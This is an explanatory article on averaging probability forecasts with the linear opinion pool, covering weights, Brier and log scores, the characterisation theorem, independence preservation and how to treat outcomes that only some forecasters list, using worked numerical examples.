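# Averaging probability forecasts: the linear opinion pool and outcomes that only some forecasters list

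## What is a linear opinion pool?

A linear opinion pool is a rule for combining several probability forecasts into one by averaging the probabilities that the forecasters gave to each possible result. The average can give some forecasters more weight than others. Suppose three climate experts put the chance of more than one degree Celsius of global warming over the next two decades at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With equal weights, their linear pool is 0.5. This example comes from *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014), a survey of the main ways to merge probabilities. Forecasters can be economists, doctors or computer models. Statisticians also call the rule the linear pool, probability averaging or a mixture.

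### The formula

An outcome set is a list of possible results of which exactly one will happen. For tomorrow's weather, the set might be rain, cloud and sun, with a rule for a day that has all three, such as counting any day with rain as rain. A forecast is one forecaster's probabilities for the outcomes in the set, and these sum to 1.

Take two forecasters, Anna and Ben, who both give probabilities for rain, cloud and sun:

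| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The figure for rain is half of Anna's 0.6 plus half of Ben's 0.2, and the other two columns work the same way. In general, for n forecasters and any outcome x:

pooled probability of x = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + … + wₙpₙ(x)

Here pᵢ(x) is the probability that forecaster i gave to x, and wᵢ is that forecaster's weight. No weight is negative, and the weights sum to 1. If Anna gets a weight of 0.75 and Ben 0.25, the pool moves closer to her forecast, to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If Anna gets a weight of 1 and Ben 0, the pool is the same as Anna's forecast. Dietrich and List still count this as a linear pool and call it an "expert rule" or "dictatorship".

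The pooled probabilities always sum to 1. Each forecaster's probabilities sum to 1, so each forecaster contributes exactly his or her weight to the total, and the weights sum to 1. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, for example, Anna contributes 0.75 × (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75 and Ben contributes 0.25 × (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5) = 0.25. A linear pool therefore needs no rescaling, unlike a geometric mean.

This depends on each forecaster having the same weight for every outcome. Suppose we give Anna a weight of 0.75 on rain, where she may have some special skill, and weight the two forecasters equally, at 0.5 each, on cloud and sun. The pooled values are then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, which sum to 1.1. Dietrich and List point out that when weights vary from event to event, the results can violate the rules of probability in this way.

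### A lottery over forecasters

The same probabilities result from tossing a fair coin, taking Anna's forecast on heads and Ben's on tails, and then drawing the weather at random from the chosen forecast. Rain comes out with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, the pooled figure. In a thousand rounds, about 300 rainy days would come from Anna's forecast and about 100 from Ben's. With unequal weights, a lottery that picks forecaster i with probability wᵢ replaces the coin. Statisticians call the result a finite mixture, and *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of work on combining forecasts, defines the linear pool as one.

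The lottery is also a practical way to pool forecasts. Many epidemic models produce a set of simulated futures instead of a table of probabilities. You can pool such models with equal weights by combining the same number of simulated futures from each into one set.

*Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) treats the forecasts as alternative predictions of the future, each with probability wᵢ of being the true one. Taken literally, this interpretation is strange because it leaves no room for Anna and Ben both being somewhat wrong. One can average forecasts without believing it, but it explains why disagreement between forecasters stays in the result as extra uncertainty.

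Suppose one model predicts a mean of 100 hospital admissions next week with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10, and another predicts a mean of 120 with a standard deviation of 5. The equally weighted pool has a mean of 110. Shandross and colleagues give a formula that splits its variance, the square of the standard deviation, into two parts. The first is the average of the models' variances, (100 + 25) / 2 = 62.5. The second is the average squared distance of the models' means from 110, which is 100. The total is 162.5, so the pool's standard deviation is about 12.7, larger than either model's. Whether the larger spread is desirable depends on why the models differ. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, a study of how to pool disease forecasts, explains that linear pooling assumes the difference between predictions is meaningful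 and retains it, whereas another method might treat it as something like sampling error.

### Origin and present uses

Dietrich and List trace the rule to the statistician Mervyn Stone in 1961 "or even Laplace", the French mathematician who worked around 1800. Maynard-Reid and Chajewska (2013), in *Aggregating Learned Probabilistic Beliefs*, write that Stone proposed it but that Laplace generally gets the credit. Stone considered a group that must make one decision together, whose members agree on how good or bad each result would be and disagree only about the probabilities. He suggested averaging their probabilities and choosing the action that looks best under the average. He noted that equal weights make the procedure democratic.

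Central banks now routinely publish linear pools. For its *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters*, the Philadelphia Fed surveyed 32 forecasters and charted their mean probabilities for 11 ranges of economic growth and 10 ranges of unemployment. The same release includes a simpler pool for a yes-or-no event. The forecasters' mean probability that the economy would shrink that quarter was 13.3%, down from 25.1% in the previous survey. The ECB (2026), the euro area's central bank, received 62 responses to its own survey in January 2026 and charted the average probability that respondents gave to each range of inflation, growth and unemployment.

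The linear pool is also used in public health, where teams of modellers send their predictions for influenza or COVID-19 to a shared "hub" that combines them. Shandross and colleagues describe the linear pool as one of two common ways to combine probabilistic predictions, and their software package has a function for it. The package is part of a wider family of hub software that supported more than a dozen such projects in 2024–2025.

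### Where the weights come from

The simplest method gives each of the n forecasters the same weight, 1/n. An alternative is to give more weight to people who have forecast well before. Carvalho and Larson (2012), in *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool*, see two problems with this. Measuring performance requires known outcomes, which may not exist yet when the pooled forecast is needed, and past success is not necessarily a good guide to future success.

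*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes one way to weight experts when few outcomes are known, which Roger Cooke proposed in 1991. The experts first complete a preliminary exercise, and their weights depend on how well calibrated and how informative their answers are. The same text mentions cruder options, such as choosing the weights by judgement, or ranking the experts and making the weights proportional to rank. With three experts, ranking gives weights of 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6 from worst to best.

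The set-up determines the right weights in one case, when each forecast is just the frequency in the forecaster's own data and no two forecasters share any data. Suppose a doctor has followed 300 patients, of whom 60 had some complication, and a colleague has followed 100 other patients, of whom 60 had it. They report 0.2 and 0.6. If each report is weighted by that doctor's share of the 400 patients, the pool is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is the rate among all the patients together (120 in 400). Maynard-Reid and Chajewska state the general result. Few real forecasters meet these conditions (economists mostly read the same statistics), so the result is more useful for interpreting the weights than for choosing them.

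Weights can also depend on the forecasts themselves. Carvalho and Larson describe experts who repeatedly revise their forecasts, each time averaging in everyone else's and giving the most weight to those closest to their own. In their example, three experts give an outcome probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.2. Equal weights yield 0.383. Under their procedure the experts converge on 0.3175, a linear pool of the three original forecasts with less weight on the 0.9. The lower weight is attractive if the expert who gave 0.9 has made a mistake, but much less so if she knows something the others do not.

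### Scores and calibration

Comparing pooling rules requires a way to score forecasts once the outcome is known. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, shows that scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened encourages them to exaggerate. For example, a forecaster might believe that the chances of sun, cloud and rain are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If she reports these probabilities, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she instead reports that sun is certain, her expected score rises to 0.7.

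Two standard scores do not have this fault. Neyman writes both as rewards, but forecasters often use them as penalties, where lower is better.

The Brier score is the sum, over all outcomes, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. If it rains, Anna and Ben's equally weighted pool of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) scores 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.54. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for one that puts all its probability on a wrong outcome. The forecaster who was tempted to exaggerate now has an expected penalty of 0.46 if she reports what she believes, compared with 0.60 if she claims to be certain.

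The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If it rains, the pool scores −ln 0.4, or about 0.92, regardless of how the remaining 0.6 was split between cloud and sun. The penalty rises steeply for small probabilities. It is 4.6 if the forecaster gave the actual outcome 1%, and infinite if she gave it 0. A single infinite score makes her average infinite, however good her other forecasts are. The Brier score for the same forecast is at most 2.

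Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so checking it takes many forecasts. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance on 200 different days, good calibration means rain on about 140 of them. If it rained on only 100, her 70% was too high. Accuracy requires more than calibration. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts 30% every day is well calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

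### The need for a common list

Anna and Ben both gave probabilities for rain, cloud and sun, so the formula had a number from each of them in every column. In the central banks' surveys, every economist likewise assigns probabilities to the same ranges. The theory also assumes shared outcomes. Dietrich and List begin with one fixed set of possible worlds for the whole group, and Carvalho and Larson begin with one set of mutually exclusive outcomes over which every expert distributes probability.

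Open questions do not come with such a list. For example, forecasters asked who will next lead a political party may write down any names they like. Anna gives Khan 0.6 and Lopez 0.4, while Ben gives Khan 0.5 and Meyer 0.5. With equal weights, Khan gets 0.55. For Meyer, the formula needs a probability from Anna, but she didn't give one. People usually enter zero for her because her two probabilities already sum to 1. But her list doesn't show whether she considered Meyer and ruled him out or didn't think of him.

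## Which properties does averaging outcome by outcome have?

The entry for Meyer matters because averaging uses every input, including zeros. A pooling rule is any method that turns the forecasts p₁, …, pₙ into one pooled forecast p, whose probabilities again sum to 1. Statisticians describe pooling rules by their properties, or axioms. Averaging has several simple properties, and two of them together rule out every other pooling rule when there are three or more outcomes.

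### Unanimity and zero preservation

If every forecaster gives an outcome x the same probability a, the linear pool also gives x probability a. Anna and Ben both gave cloud 0.3, so their pool gives it 0.3 whatever their weights. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew call this local unanimity preservation, because the forecasters need to agree about only one outcome. A weaker, global version applies only when they agree about every outcome.

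Some sensible-looking rules lack the local property. The geometric pool, for example, takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and then rescales the results to sum to 1. With equal weights, Anna and Ben's geometric means are 0.346 for rain, 0.300 for cloud and 0.224 for sun. These sum to 0.870, so rescaling raises the probability of cloud to 0.345, although both forecasters gave it 0.3.

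Zero preservation is the special case where a = 0, meaning that an outcome everyone gives 0 stays at 0. If Anna and Ben both give snow 0, their pooled probability is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0. The pooled probability is above 0 if at least one forecaster with positive weight gives the outcome a positive probability. If Ben gave snow 0.02 and Anna still gave it 0, the pooled probability would be 0.01.

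Unanimity is a more questionable property than it sounds. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a case from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a doctor is 97% confident about the right dose of a drug and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident of the same dose. The linear pool must lie between the two figures because it is a weighted average, yet the colleague's opinion seems to be a reason for more confidence than 97%. This objection is much stronger if the doctors relied on separate evidence than if they relied on the same source.

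### One outcome at a time

Outcome-wise dependence means that the pooled probability of x depends only on the probabilities that the forecasters gave to x. In symbols, there is a function fₓ for each outcome such that

p(x) = fₓ(p₁(x), …, pₙ(x)).

The definition allows a different function for each outcome, say averaging for rain and something else for sun.

Suppose Ben moves 0.4 from sun to cloud, which changes his forecast from (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). With equal weights, the linear pool still gives rain a probability of 0.4. The geometric pool's probability of rain falls from 0.398 to 0.383, even though no forecaster has changed their probability of rain.

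Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, give three reasons to want this property. First, a group's view on an issue should arguably depend only on its members' views on that issue. Second, pooling one event at a time takes less information and less computing. Third, it prevents some manipulation, because whoever draws up the list of events cannot change the pooled probability of one event by adding or removing others.

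They also describe a case where the property looks wrong. If a committee wants the probability of "a blizzard or an interest-rate increase", it would be odd to look only at the probability each member gave to the combination and ignore what the members think about blizzards and interest rates separately.

### Merging outcomes

Marginalisation means that merging outcomes before pooling gives the same answer as merging them afterwards. Suppose Lee and Ortiz are Democrats, Shaw is a Republican, and one of the three will win a seat:

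| | Lee | Ortiz | Shaw | Any Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Pooling the candidates' probabilities and then adding Lee's 0.3 to Ortiz's 0.2 gives 0.5, and so does pooling the party totals of 0.6 and 0.4. For any set E of outcomes, p(E) = w₁p₁(E) + … + wₙpₙ(E), because the order of the additions does not matter.

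With the geometric pool, it matters whether you pool or add first. Pooling the party totals gives a Democrat a probability of 0.5, while pooling the three candidates and then adding gives about 0.45. The party's pooled probability therefore depends on whether its candidates are listed by name.

Marginalisation and outcome-wise dependence are closely related. Suppose you merge all the outcomes into "Democrat" and "not Democrat" before pooling. If this doesn't change the pooled probability of a Democrat, that probability can depend only on the probability each forecaster gave to a Democrat. Dietrich and List credit the statistician Kevin McConway with proving in 1981 that marginalisation is equivalent to pooling event by event.

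### Agreement about what to do

Expected values average in the same way as probabilities. Suppose a market stall earns £100 if it rains, nothing if it is cloudy and £60 if it is sunny. Its expected earnings are £66 under Anna's forecast and £50 under Ben's. Under their equally weighted pool they are £58, the average of the two. If the alternative is a job that pays £45 for certain, the stall has higher expected earnings under all three forecasts.

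So if all the forecasters value the results the same way and all expect one option to be better than another, someone who decides using the linear pool will also prefer that option. This suits the kind of group Stone had in mind, whose members disagree only about probabilities. Elkin and Pettigrew use a theorem by the economist Philippe Mongin to show the converse, that if a pooled forecast is not a weighted average of the individual forecasts, there are two options that all the forecasters would rank one way and someone using the pooled forecast would rank the other way.

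The guarantee no longer holds if people value the results differently. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, Jasper and Kamal are deciding whether to see a film called *Ocean*, which is either a nature documentary or a heist movie. Jasper gives "documentary" a probability of 3/4 and Kamal gives it 1/4. Each would get a utility of 3 from the kind of film he thinks more likely and −5 from the other, so each has an expected utility of 1 from going, compared with 0 for staying home. Their pooled probability is 1/2, which gives going an expected utility of −1 by either man's values.

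### The characterisation theorem

János Aczél and Carl Wagner in 1980, and McConway in 1981, proved that only the linear pool has these properties. *Arithmetic Probability Pooling* (Wagner, 2014) presents a version of the result for sets of at least three outcomes and pooling rules defined for every possible combination of forecasts. Under these conditions, a rule has outcome-wise dependence and zero preservation if and only if it is a weighted average with the same non-negative weights for every outcome.

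The proof shows that any rule with both properties must treat all outcomes the same way, although neither property requires this on its own or is defined in terms of averaging. In the earlier example, which broke this condition by giving Anna extra weight only for rain, the pooled values summed to 1.1.

Take Anna and Ben, and let x stand for the pair of probabilities that they give to rain, y for the pair that they give to cloud, and 1 − x − y for what each has left, which goes to sun. Any other outcome gets 0 from both and so, by zero preservation, 0 in the pool. The pooled probabilities must sum to 1:

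f_rain(x) + f_cloud(y) + f_sun(1 − x − y) = 1.

Now suppose both forecasters decide that rain is impossible and move all its probability to cloud. Rain drops to 0 in the pool, and the sum becomes

f_cloud(x + y) + f_sun(1 − x − y) = 1.

Nobody changed their forecast for sun, so its pooled probability is the same in both equations. Cloud must therefore have gained exactly what rain lost:

f_cloud(x + y) = f_rain(x) + f_cloud(y).

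If y is 0, this reduces to f_cloud(x) = f_rain(x). The same argument works for any two outcomes, so a single function f applies to all of them, and

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y).

This is Cauchy's equation. It lets us split the pair x into Anna's part and Ben's part, so f(a, b) = f(a, 0) + f(0, b). We call Anna's part g(a), so g(a) = f(a, 0). Since g(1) = g(½) + g(½), g(½) is half of g(1). In the same way, g(0.37) is 0.37 times g(1), and likewise for every other fraction.

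That leaves numbers like 1/√2 that are not ratios of whole numbers. Pooled probabilities are never negative, so g(s + t) = g(s) + g(t) is at least g(s), and g never falls as its input rises. Since 1/√2 lies between 0.707 and 0.708, g(1/√2) lies between 0.707 × g(1) and 0.708 × g(1). Closer fractions narrow this range as far as you like, so g(a) = w₁a for every a, where w₁ = g(1). Ben's part is likewise w₂b, so f(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b. If both forecasters are certain of rain, every other outcome gets 0 and rain must get 1, so w₁ + w₂ = 1.

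The proof assumes that probabilities can take any value from 0 to 1. Wagner reports a much more restrictive result when both the forecasts and the pool must be in whole percentages. With three or more outcomes, the only rules that then satisfy outcome-wise dependence are those that always copy one particular forecaster and those that always return the same fixed forecast. An average fails because 1% and 2% average to 1.5%. The remedy is to let the pool have more decimal places than the forecasts. A group that must give yes-or-no verdicts has no such remedy, because the only permitted values are 0 and 1. Dietrich and List show that similar conditions then lead to a dictator, a member whose verdicts the group always adopts.

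### Dropping zero preservation

Without zero preservation, outcome-wise dependence still leaves little room. Wagner states the result, which he proved with Aczél and C. T. Ng in 1984. For three or more outcomes, the pool must be either an ordinary weighted average or

p(x) = w₁p₁(x) + … + wₙpₙ(x) + (1 − w₁ − … − wₙ) q(x),

where q is a fixed distribution that does not depend on the forecasts. It acts like an extra forecaster who never changes his mind.

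For example, suppose Anna and Ben each have a weight of 0.4, and q has the remaining 0.2 and assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of rain, cloud and sun. Rain gets 0.24 + 0.08 + 0.067, or about 0.387. If Anna and Ben both gave sun a probability of 0, the pool would still give it about 0.067. Someone who thinks that forecasters neglect the past could use historical frequencies as q.

If the outcome set is finite, some weights in this formula can be negative. In Wagner's example, all the forecasters but one have zero weight. With three outcomes, the remaining forecaster has a weight of −½ and q is again even, so the pooled probability of x is (1 − p(x))/2, where p(x) is that forecaster's probability. Ben's forecast of (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) becomes (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), so the pooled probability of an outcome falls as his own probability for it rises. We can exclude this undesirable rule by also requiring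 that raising the forecasts for an outcome never lowers its pooled probability.

### Why two outcomes are different

The proof moved probability from rain to cloud while holding sun fixed. With only two outcomes, there is no third to hold fixed, so many other rules become possible. One is to average log-odds. An event with probability x has odds x/(1 − x), and its log-odds are the logarithm of its odds.

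Suppose Anna gives a recession a probability of 0.9 and Ben gives it 0.5. Their odds are 9 and 1. Averaging the logarithms of the odds is equivalent to taking their geometric mean, which is 3, or a probability of 0.75. The linear pool would give 0.7. For "no recession" their odds are 1/9 and 1, so the geometric mean is 1/3 and the probability is 0.25. The two results sum to 1, and each depends only on the probabilities for that outcome. The rule also preserves zeros, but it needs a convention for when one forecaster says 0 and the other says 1, such as returning 0.5.

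On the three-outcome weather forecast, the same method combines Anna and Ben's figures into 0.380 for rain, 0.300 for cloud and 0.250 for sun, which sum to 0.930 when they should sum to 1. Rescaling corrects the sum but makes the figure for rain depend on the forecasts for cloud and sun.

The theorem therefore applies when forecasters spread their probability over 11 ranges of growth, but it gives no reason to average their forecasts on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the economy will shrink this quarter.

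### Events that do not form a full list

Forecasters often give probabilities for several events, any number of which could happen. In its usual form, the theorem covers such events only if the forecasters also give probabilities for every combination that "and" and "or" can produce. Dietrich and List point out that real committees rarely do this. People may have no interest in "a blizzard or an interest-rate increase", or no idea how likely it is, since that depends on how the two are related. The number of combinations also grows quickly, from 16 for two logically independent events to more than four billion for five.

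Dietrich and List therefore require only that if an event is on the agenda, its negation is too. For example, an agenda could contain a blizzard, a rate increase and a rail strike, with their negations. Any probabilities for the three events are consistent, because none of the three logically excludes or implies another. You could average the log-odds for each event without breaking any rule of probability. Pooling event by event and preserving unanimous certainty therefore no longer guarantee that the pool averages the probabilities themselves.

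To recover the result, Dietrich and List add a stronger condition. If every forecaster's stated probabilities are consistent with certainty about some combination of events, the pooled probabilities must be too. Suppose Anna gives the three events 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and Ben gives them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Each set sums to 1, so each forecaster could privately be certain that exactly one of the three will happen. The pooled probabilities are consistent with that certainty only if they also sum to 1. This restores the first equation of the proof, and therefore the weighted average.

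The condition is demanding because it requires the average to preserve beliefs that the forecasters may not hold. Dietrich and List admit that such variants are less compelling than plain preservation of certainty. A somewhat weaker condition, about conditional certainty, is enough if the events are more closely linked logically. Their example has three claims: atmospheric CO₂ is above some threshold, CO₂ above this threshold would make Arctic summers ice-free, and Arctic summers are ice-free. The first two claims together imply the third.

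### Independent events

Two events are independent if the probability of both equals the product of their separate probabilities. Averaging usually destroys this relation, even when every forecaster agrees on it. Suppose Anna gives each of two independent events, A and B, a probability of 0.9, while Ben gives each of them 0.1:

| | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
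| Ben | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

The pool gives each event a probability of 0.41 + 0.09 = 0.5. If the events were still independent, the probability of both would be 0.25, but the pool gives 0.41. Conditioning on A raises the pooled probability of B from 0.5 to 0.82.

The lottery over forecasters explains this. If the coin picks Anna's forecast, both events are likely, and if it picks Ben's, both are unlikely. Seeing A happen is evidence that the coin picked Anna. For two forecasters with weights w and 1 − w, the gap between the pooled probability of both events and the product is

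w(1 − w) × (difference over A) × (difference over B).

Here the gap is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16. It is zero only if one forecaster has all the weight or the two agree about A or about B, the exceptions Elkin and Pettigrew list. When the disagreements are small, so is the gap. In *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, Pennock and Wellman (2013) use an example in which one person gives two events probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.8 and 0.6. The pool gives a probability of 0.365 that both events happen, while the product of their pooled probabilities is 0.3575.

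### Should a pool preserve independence?

Wagner (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*, notes that people have often recommended that pooling preserve any independence on which all the experts agree. Robert Laddaga objected to averaging in 1977 because it can fail to do this. He argued that theory usually determines which events are independent before anyone assigns probabilities, so a pooling rule that doesn't preserve their independence is defective.

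Lehrer and Wagner (1983), in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue*, replied that requiring a rule to preserve all shared independence is too restrictive. With three or more outcomes, a rule that has outcome-wise dependence and zero preservation must be a weighted average. If it must also preserve all shared independence, it gives one forecaster all the weight.

Their proof needs only one case. Anna gives three outcomes probabilities of 0, ½ and ½, and Ben gives them ½, ½ and 0. Anna gives the event "first or second" ½ and the event "second or third" 1, while Ben gives them 1 and ½. Both give ½ to the overlap, the second outcome, so the events are independent for each forecaster. With equal weights, the pool gives each event ¾, so independence would require the overlap to have probability 0.5625, but the pool gives it 0.5. If w is Anna's weight, independence requires (1 − w/2)(½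 + w/2) = ½, and the only solutions are w = 0 and w = 1. This case relies on each forecaster being certain of one of the events, but Lehrer and Wagner give another without certainties for four or more outcomes.

Lehrer and Wagner also doubted that most of this independence is worth keeping. Suppose four racehorses have chances of 4/9, 2/9, 1/9 and 2/9 of winning. The event "the first or second horse wins" has probability 6/9, and "the second or third horse wins" has probability 3/9. Both events occur only if the second horse wins, which has probability 2/9. This equals the product of 6/9 and 3/9, so the events are independent. A racegoer would not care about this independence or mind if pooling changed it. The candidates to lead a party are much like the horses in this respect. Lehrer and Wagner conceded in a note that independence can matter in advance for repeated trials, and that averaging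 may then cause "puzzling anomalies".

Switching to another pooling rule only partly helps. The geometric pool of Anna's and Ben's forecasts for A and B gives each of the four combinations 0.25, which keeps the events independent. Pennock and Wellman explain that the geometric pool always does this when there are only two basic events, but not always when there are more. They also report a theorem from Genest and Wagner (1987), *Further evidence against independence preservation in expert judgement synthesis*. With five or more outcomes, no rule that pools each outcome separately and then rescales preserves all shared independence, unless it copies one forecaster. Both the linear and the geometric pool are rules of this kind.

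Maynard-Reid and Chajewska add that people can agree that two features are independent and be wrong. In their example, two people each see six observations of a pair of features, A and B. The first person sees both features once, A alone once, B alone twice and neither twice. The second person's counts are 2, 1, 2 and 1. A and B are exactly independent in each sample but not in the twelve observations combined. The linear pool reproduces the combined frequencies, which were chosen to match the true probabilities. The true dependence is slight (the probability of both features is 0.25, compared with a product of 0.243). Still, the example is evidence against assuming that a unanimous judgment of independence must be knowledge, at least when people infer it from small samples.

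Elkin and Pettigrew defend preservation with an argument about betting. Bill and Sue agree that a coin toss is independent of the weather. Bill gives heads 0.25 and rain 0.7, and Sue gives them 0.6 and 0.4. They average their probabilities but still treat the toss and the weather as independent. For "heads and rain", averaging their joint probabilities gives 0.2075, while multiplying their averages for heads and rain gives 0.23375. A bookmaker can buy four bets from them, one on each combination of coin and weather, each paying $1,000 if it wins, and choose the lower of the two prices each time. He pays $947.50 in total and is certain to collect $1,000.

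Bill and Sue lose money because they quote two prices for the same bet. If they sold all four bets at the averaged joint probabilities, they would collect exactly $1,000 and lose nothing. The argument shows that a group cannot both average the joint probabilities and keep treating the events as independent, but it doesn't show which of the two to give up. Elkin and Pettigrew allow that the violation may be harmless if the aim is only to have accurate beliefs.

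Pennock and Wellman consider a compromise that preserves independence between the basic events but not between elaborate combinations of them. That seems closer to what Laddaga wanted. For a coin and the weather, Bill and Sue can pool each question separately and multiply the results. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, develop a more general approach of this kind, in which a group pools the basic events first and the results then constrain the probabilities of events built from them. Multiplying is less attractive if A and B are two seats in the same election and Anna expects a better night for the party than Ben does. A win in the first seat would then be a good reason to trust her forecast for the second, and 0.41 may be a better figure than 0.25.

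## What happens to an outcome that only some forecasters list?

When a forecaster leaves an outcome off her list, as Anna did with Meyer, the simplest choice is to enter zero as her probability for it. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) does this. Language models forecast news events, such as who would be sworn in as Nepal's prime minister, by listing up to five possible answers with probabilities. In one experiment, three copies of a model forecast the same questions, and the researchers averaged the copies' probabilities for each answer, using 0 when a copy had left that answer out.

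### The procedure

An unlisted outcome is one that at least one other forecaster names but this forecaster does not. Zero filling means counting it as probability 0 in this forecaster's forecast. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Match the names, so that two spellings of the same person count as one outcome.
2. Combine the lists into one that contains every outcome anyone named (the union of the lists).
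3. Enter 0 wherever a forecaster did not name an outcome on the combined list.
4. Average the probabilities for each outcome.

Suppose three forecasters predict who will win the election for leader of a city council:

| | Adams | Baker | Clark | Davis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | not listed |
| Forecaster 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | not listed | not listed |
| Forecaster 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | not listed | 0.5 |
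| Linear pool with zero filling | 0.433 | 0.367 | 0.033 | 0.167 |

Adams gets (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.433, and Davis gets (0 + 0 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.167. The zeros do not change any forecaster's total, so the pool still sums to 1.

### The share of forecasters who list an outcome

With equal weights, suppose k of the n forecasters list an outcome. The other n − k contribute zeros, so

pooled probability = (sum of the k stated probabilities) / n = (k/n) × (average of the k stated probabilities).

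Only Forecaster 3 of the three lists Davis, with a probability of 0.5, so the pool gives Davis 1/3 × 0.5, or about 0.17. If one forecaster in ten gives an outcome 50% and the rest leave it out, the pool gives it 5%. With unequal weights, the total weight of the forecasters who list the outcome replaces k/n, and the weighted average of their probabilities replaces the plain average. If Forecaster 3 had half of the total weight, Davis would get 0.25.

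If k of n forecasters list an outcome, its probability in an equally weighted pool can't exceed k/n. Even if Forecaster 3 were certain that Davis would win, his pooled probability would be only 0.333. An outcome's pooled probability can exceed 0.5 only if more than half of the forecasters list it.

Recruiting more forecasters of the same kind does not remove this effect. If a quarter of them list Davis and give him 40% on average, the pool gives him 10%, whether there are 40 forecasters or 4,000. Whether that is too low depends on what the other three quarters meant by leaving him out.

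The same pooled probability can also come from very different opinions. An outcome gets 5% if only one forecaster in ten lists it, at 50%, and also if all ten give it 5%. A reader who sees only the pool cannot distinguish these cases. Publishing k next to each probability would easily fix this.

### Why nobody has a veto

The support of a forecast is the set of outcomes to which it gives more than zero probability. If every forecaster has some weight, the support of the linear pool is the union of the forecasters' supports. Davis therefore stays in the pool, with probability 0.167. If he wins, the pool's log score is −ln 0.167, or about 1.8. Forecasters 1 and 2 have infinite scores because they count as giving him zero probability.

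*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists as a disadvantage of the linear pool that members of the group cannot veto an outcome they detest. This concern is reasonable if the group is choosing what to do, but it has little force in forecasting, because disliking a candidate does not make that candidate less likely to win. A veto would also let one forecaster eliminate a candidate whom all the others thought likely, simply by not listing that candidate.

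### Averaging only over those who list the outcome

Another method is to average each outcome only over the forecasters who listed it. Adams and Baker keep the same averages because they are on every list. Clark's average rises to 0.1 and Davis's to 0.5, because their stated probabilities are no longer divided by three. The four averages now sum to 1.4, so they need rescaling:

| | Adams | Baker | Clark | Davis | Sum |
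|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero filling | 0.433 | 0.367 | 0.033 | 0.167 | 1 |
| Average over listers | 0.433 | 0.367 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 1.4 |
| Average over listers, rescaled | 0.310 | 0.262 | 0.071 | 0.357 | 1 |

Davis now leads on one forecaster's word, although the other two gave all their probability to other candidates.

The distortion can be much worse in a larger group. Suppose nine forecasters are certain of Adams, and a tenth gives Adams and Davis 0.5 each. Zero filling gives Davis 0.05. The averages over listers are 0.95 for Adams and 0.5 for Davis, and rescaling reduces Davis's to 0.345. If 99 forecasters were certain of Adams and one gave Adams and Davis 0.5 each, Davis would still get about a third.

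Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, rejects this method because it violates a principle he calls Extension Invariance. Under this principle, if the probabilities someone states leave only one possible value for something they left blank, filling in that value should not change the pool. Forecaster 1's probabilities sum to 1, which commits him to 0 for Davis. If all three forecasters wrote out the zeros that their lists imply, the average over listers would give Davis 0.167 instead of 0.357, even though nobody had changed their mind. Zero filling gives 0.167 whether or not they write out the zeros.

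Pettigrew accepts that a forecaster who started to think about Davis might revise the other numbers too, but he replies that the principle concerns what people's actual probabilities commit them to, not what they would say after further thought. This seems right as an objection to averaging only over the forecasters who list Davis, which raises his average by leaving out people whose probabilities for the other outcomes already add up to 1.

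### How software can do this by accident

Forecasting software often stores one row for each probability, with columns for the forecaster and the outcome. The election forecasts take up eight rows, only one of them for Davis. If a program groups the rows by outcome and takes the mean of each group, it divides Davis's 0.5 by 1 instead of 3. The table has no blank cells to trigger a warning. The means add up to 1.4 instead of 1, which would reveal the error unless a later line of code rescales them. Dividing each outcome's total by the number of forecasters avoids the problem, as does adding the four missing rows with zeros before averaging.

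The disease-forecasting package hubEnsembles uses a table of this kind. Each row holds a single prediction, and for forecasts over categories, one column names the category (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2024, *hubEnsembles*). *Package 'hubEnsembles'* (Shandross, Howerton and Ray), the manual for version 1.0.0, does not mention absent categories.

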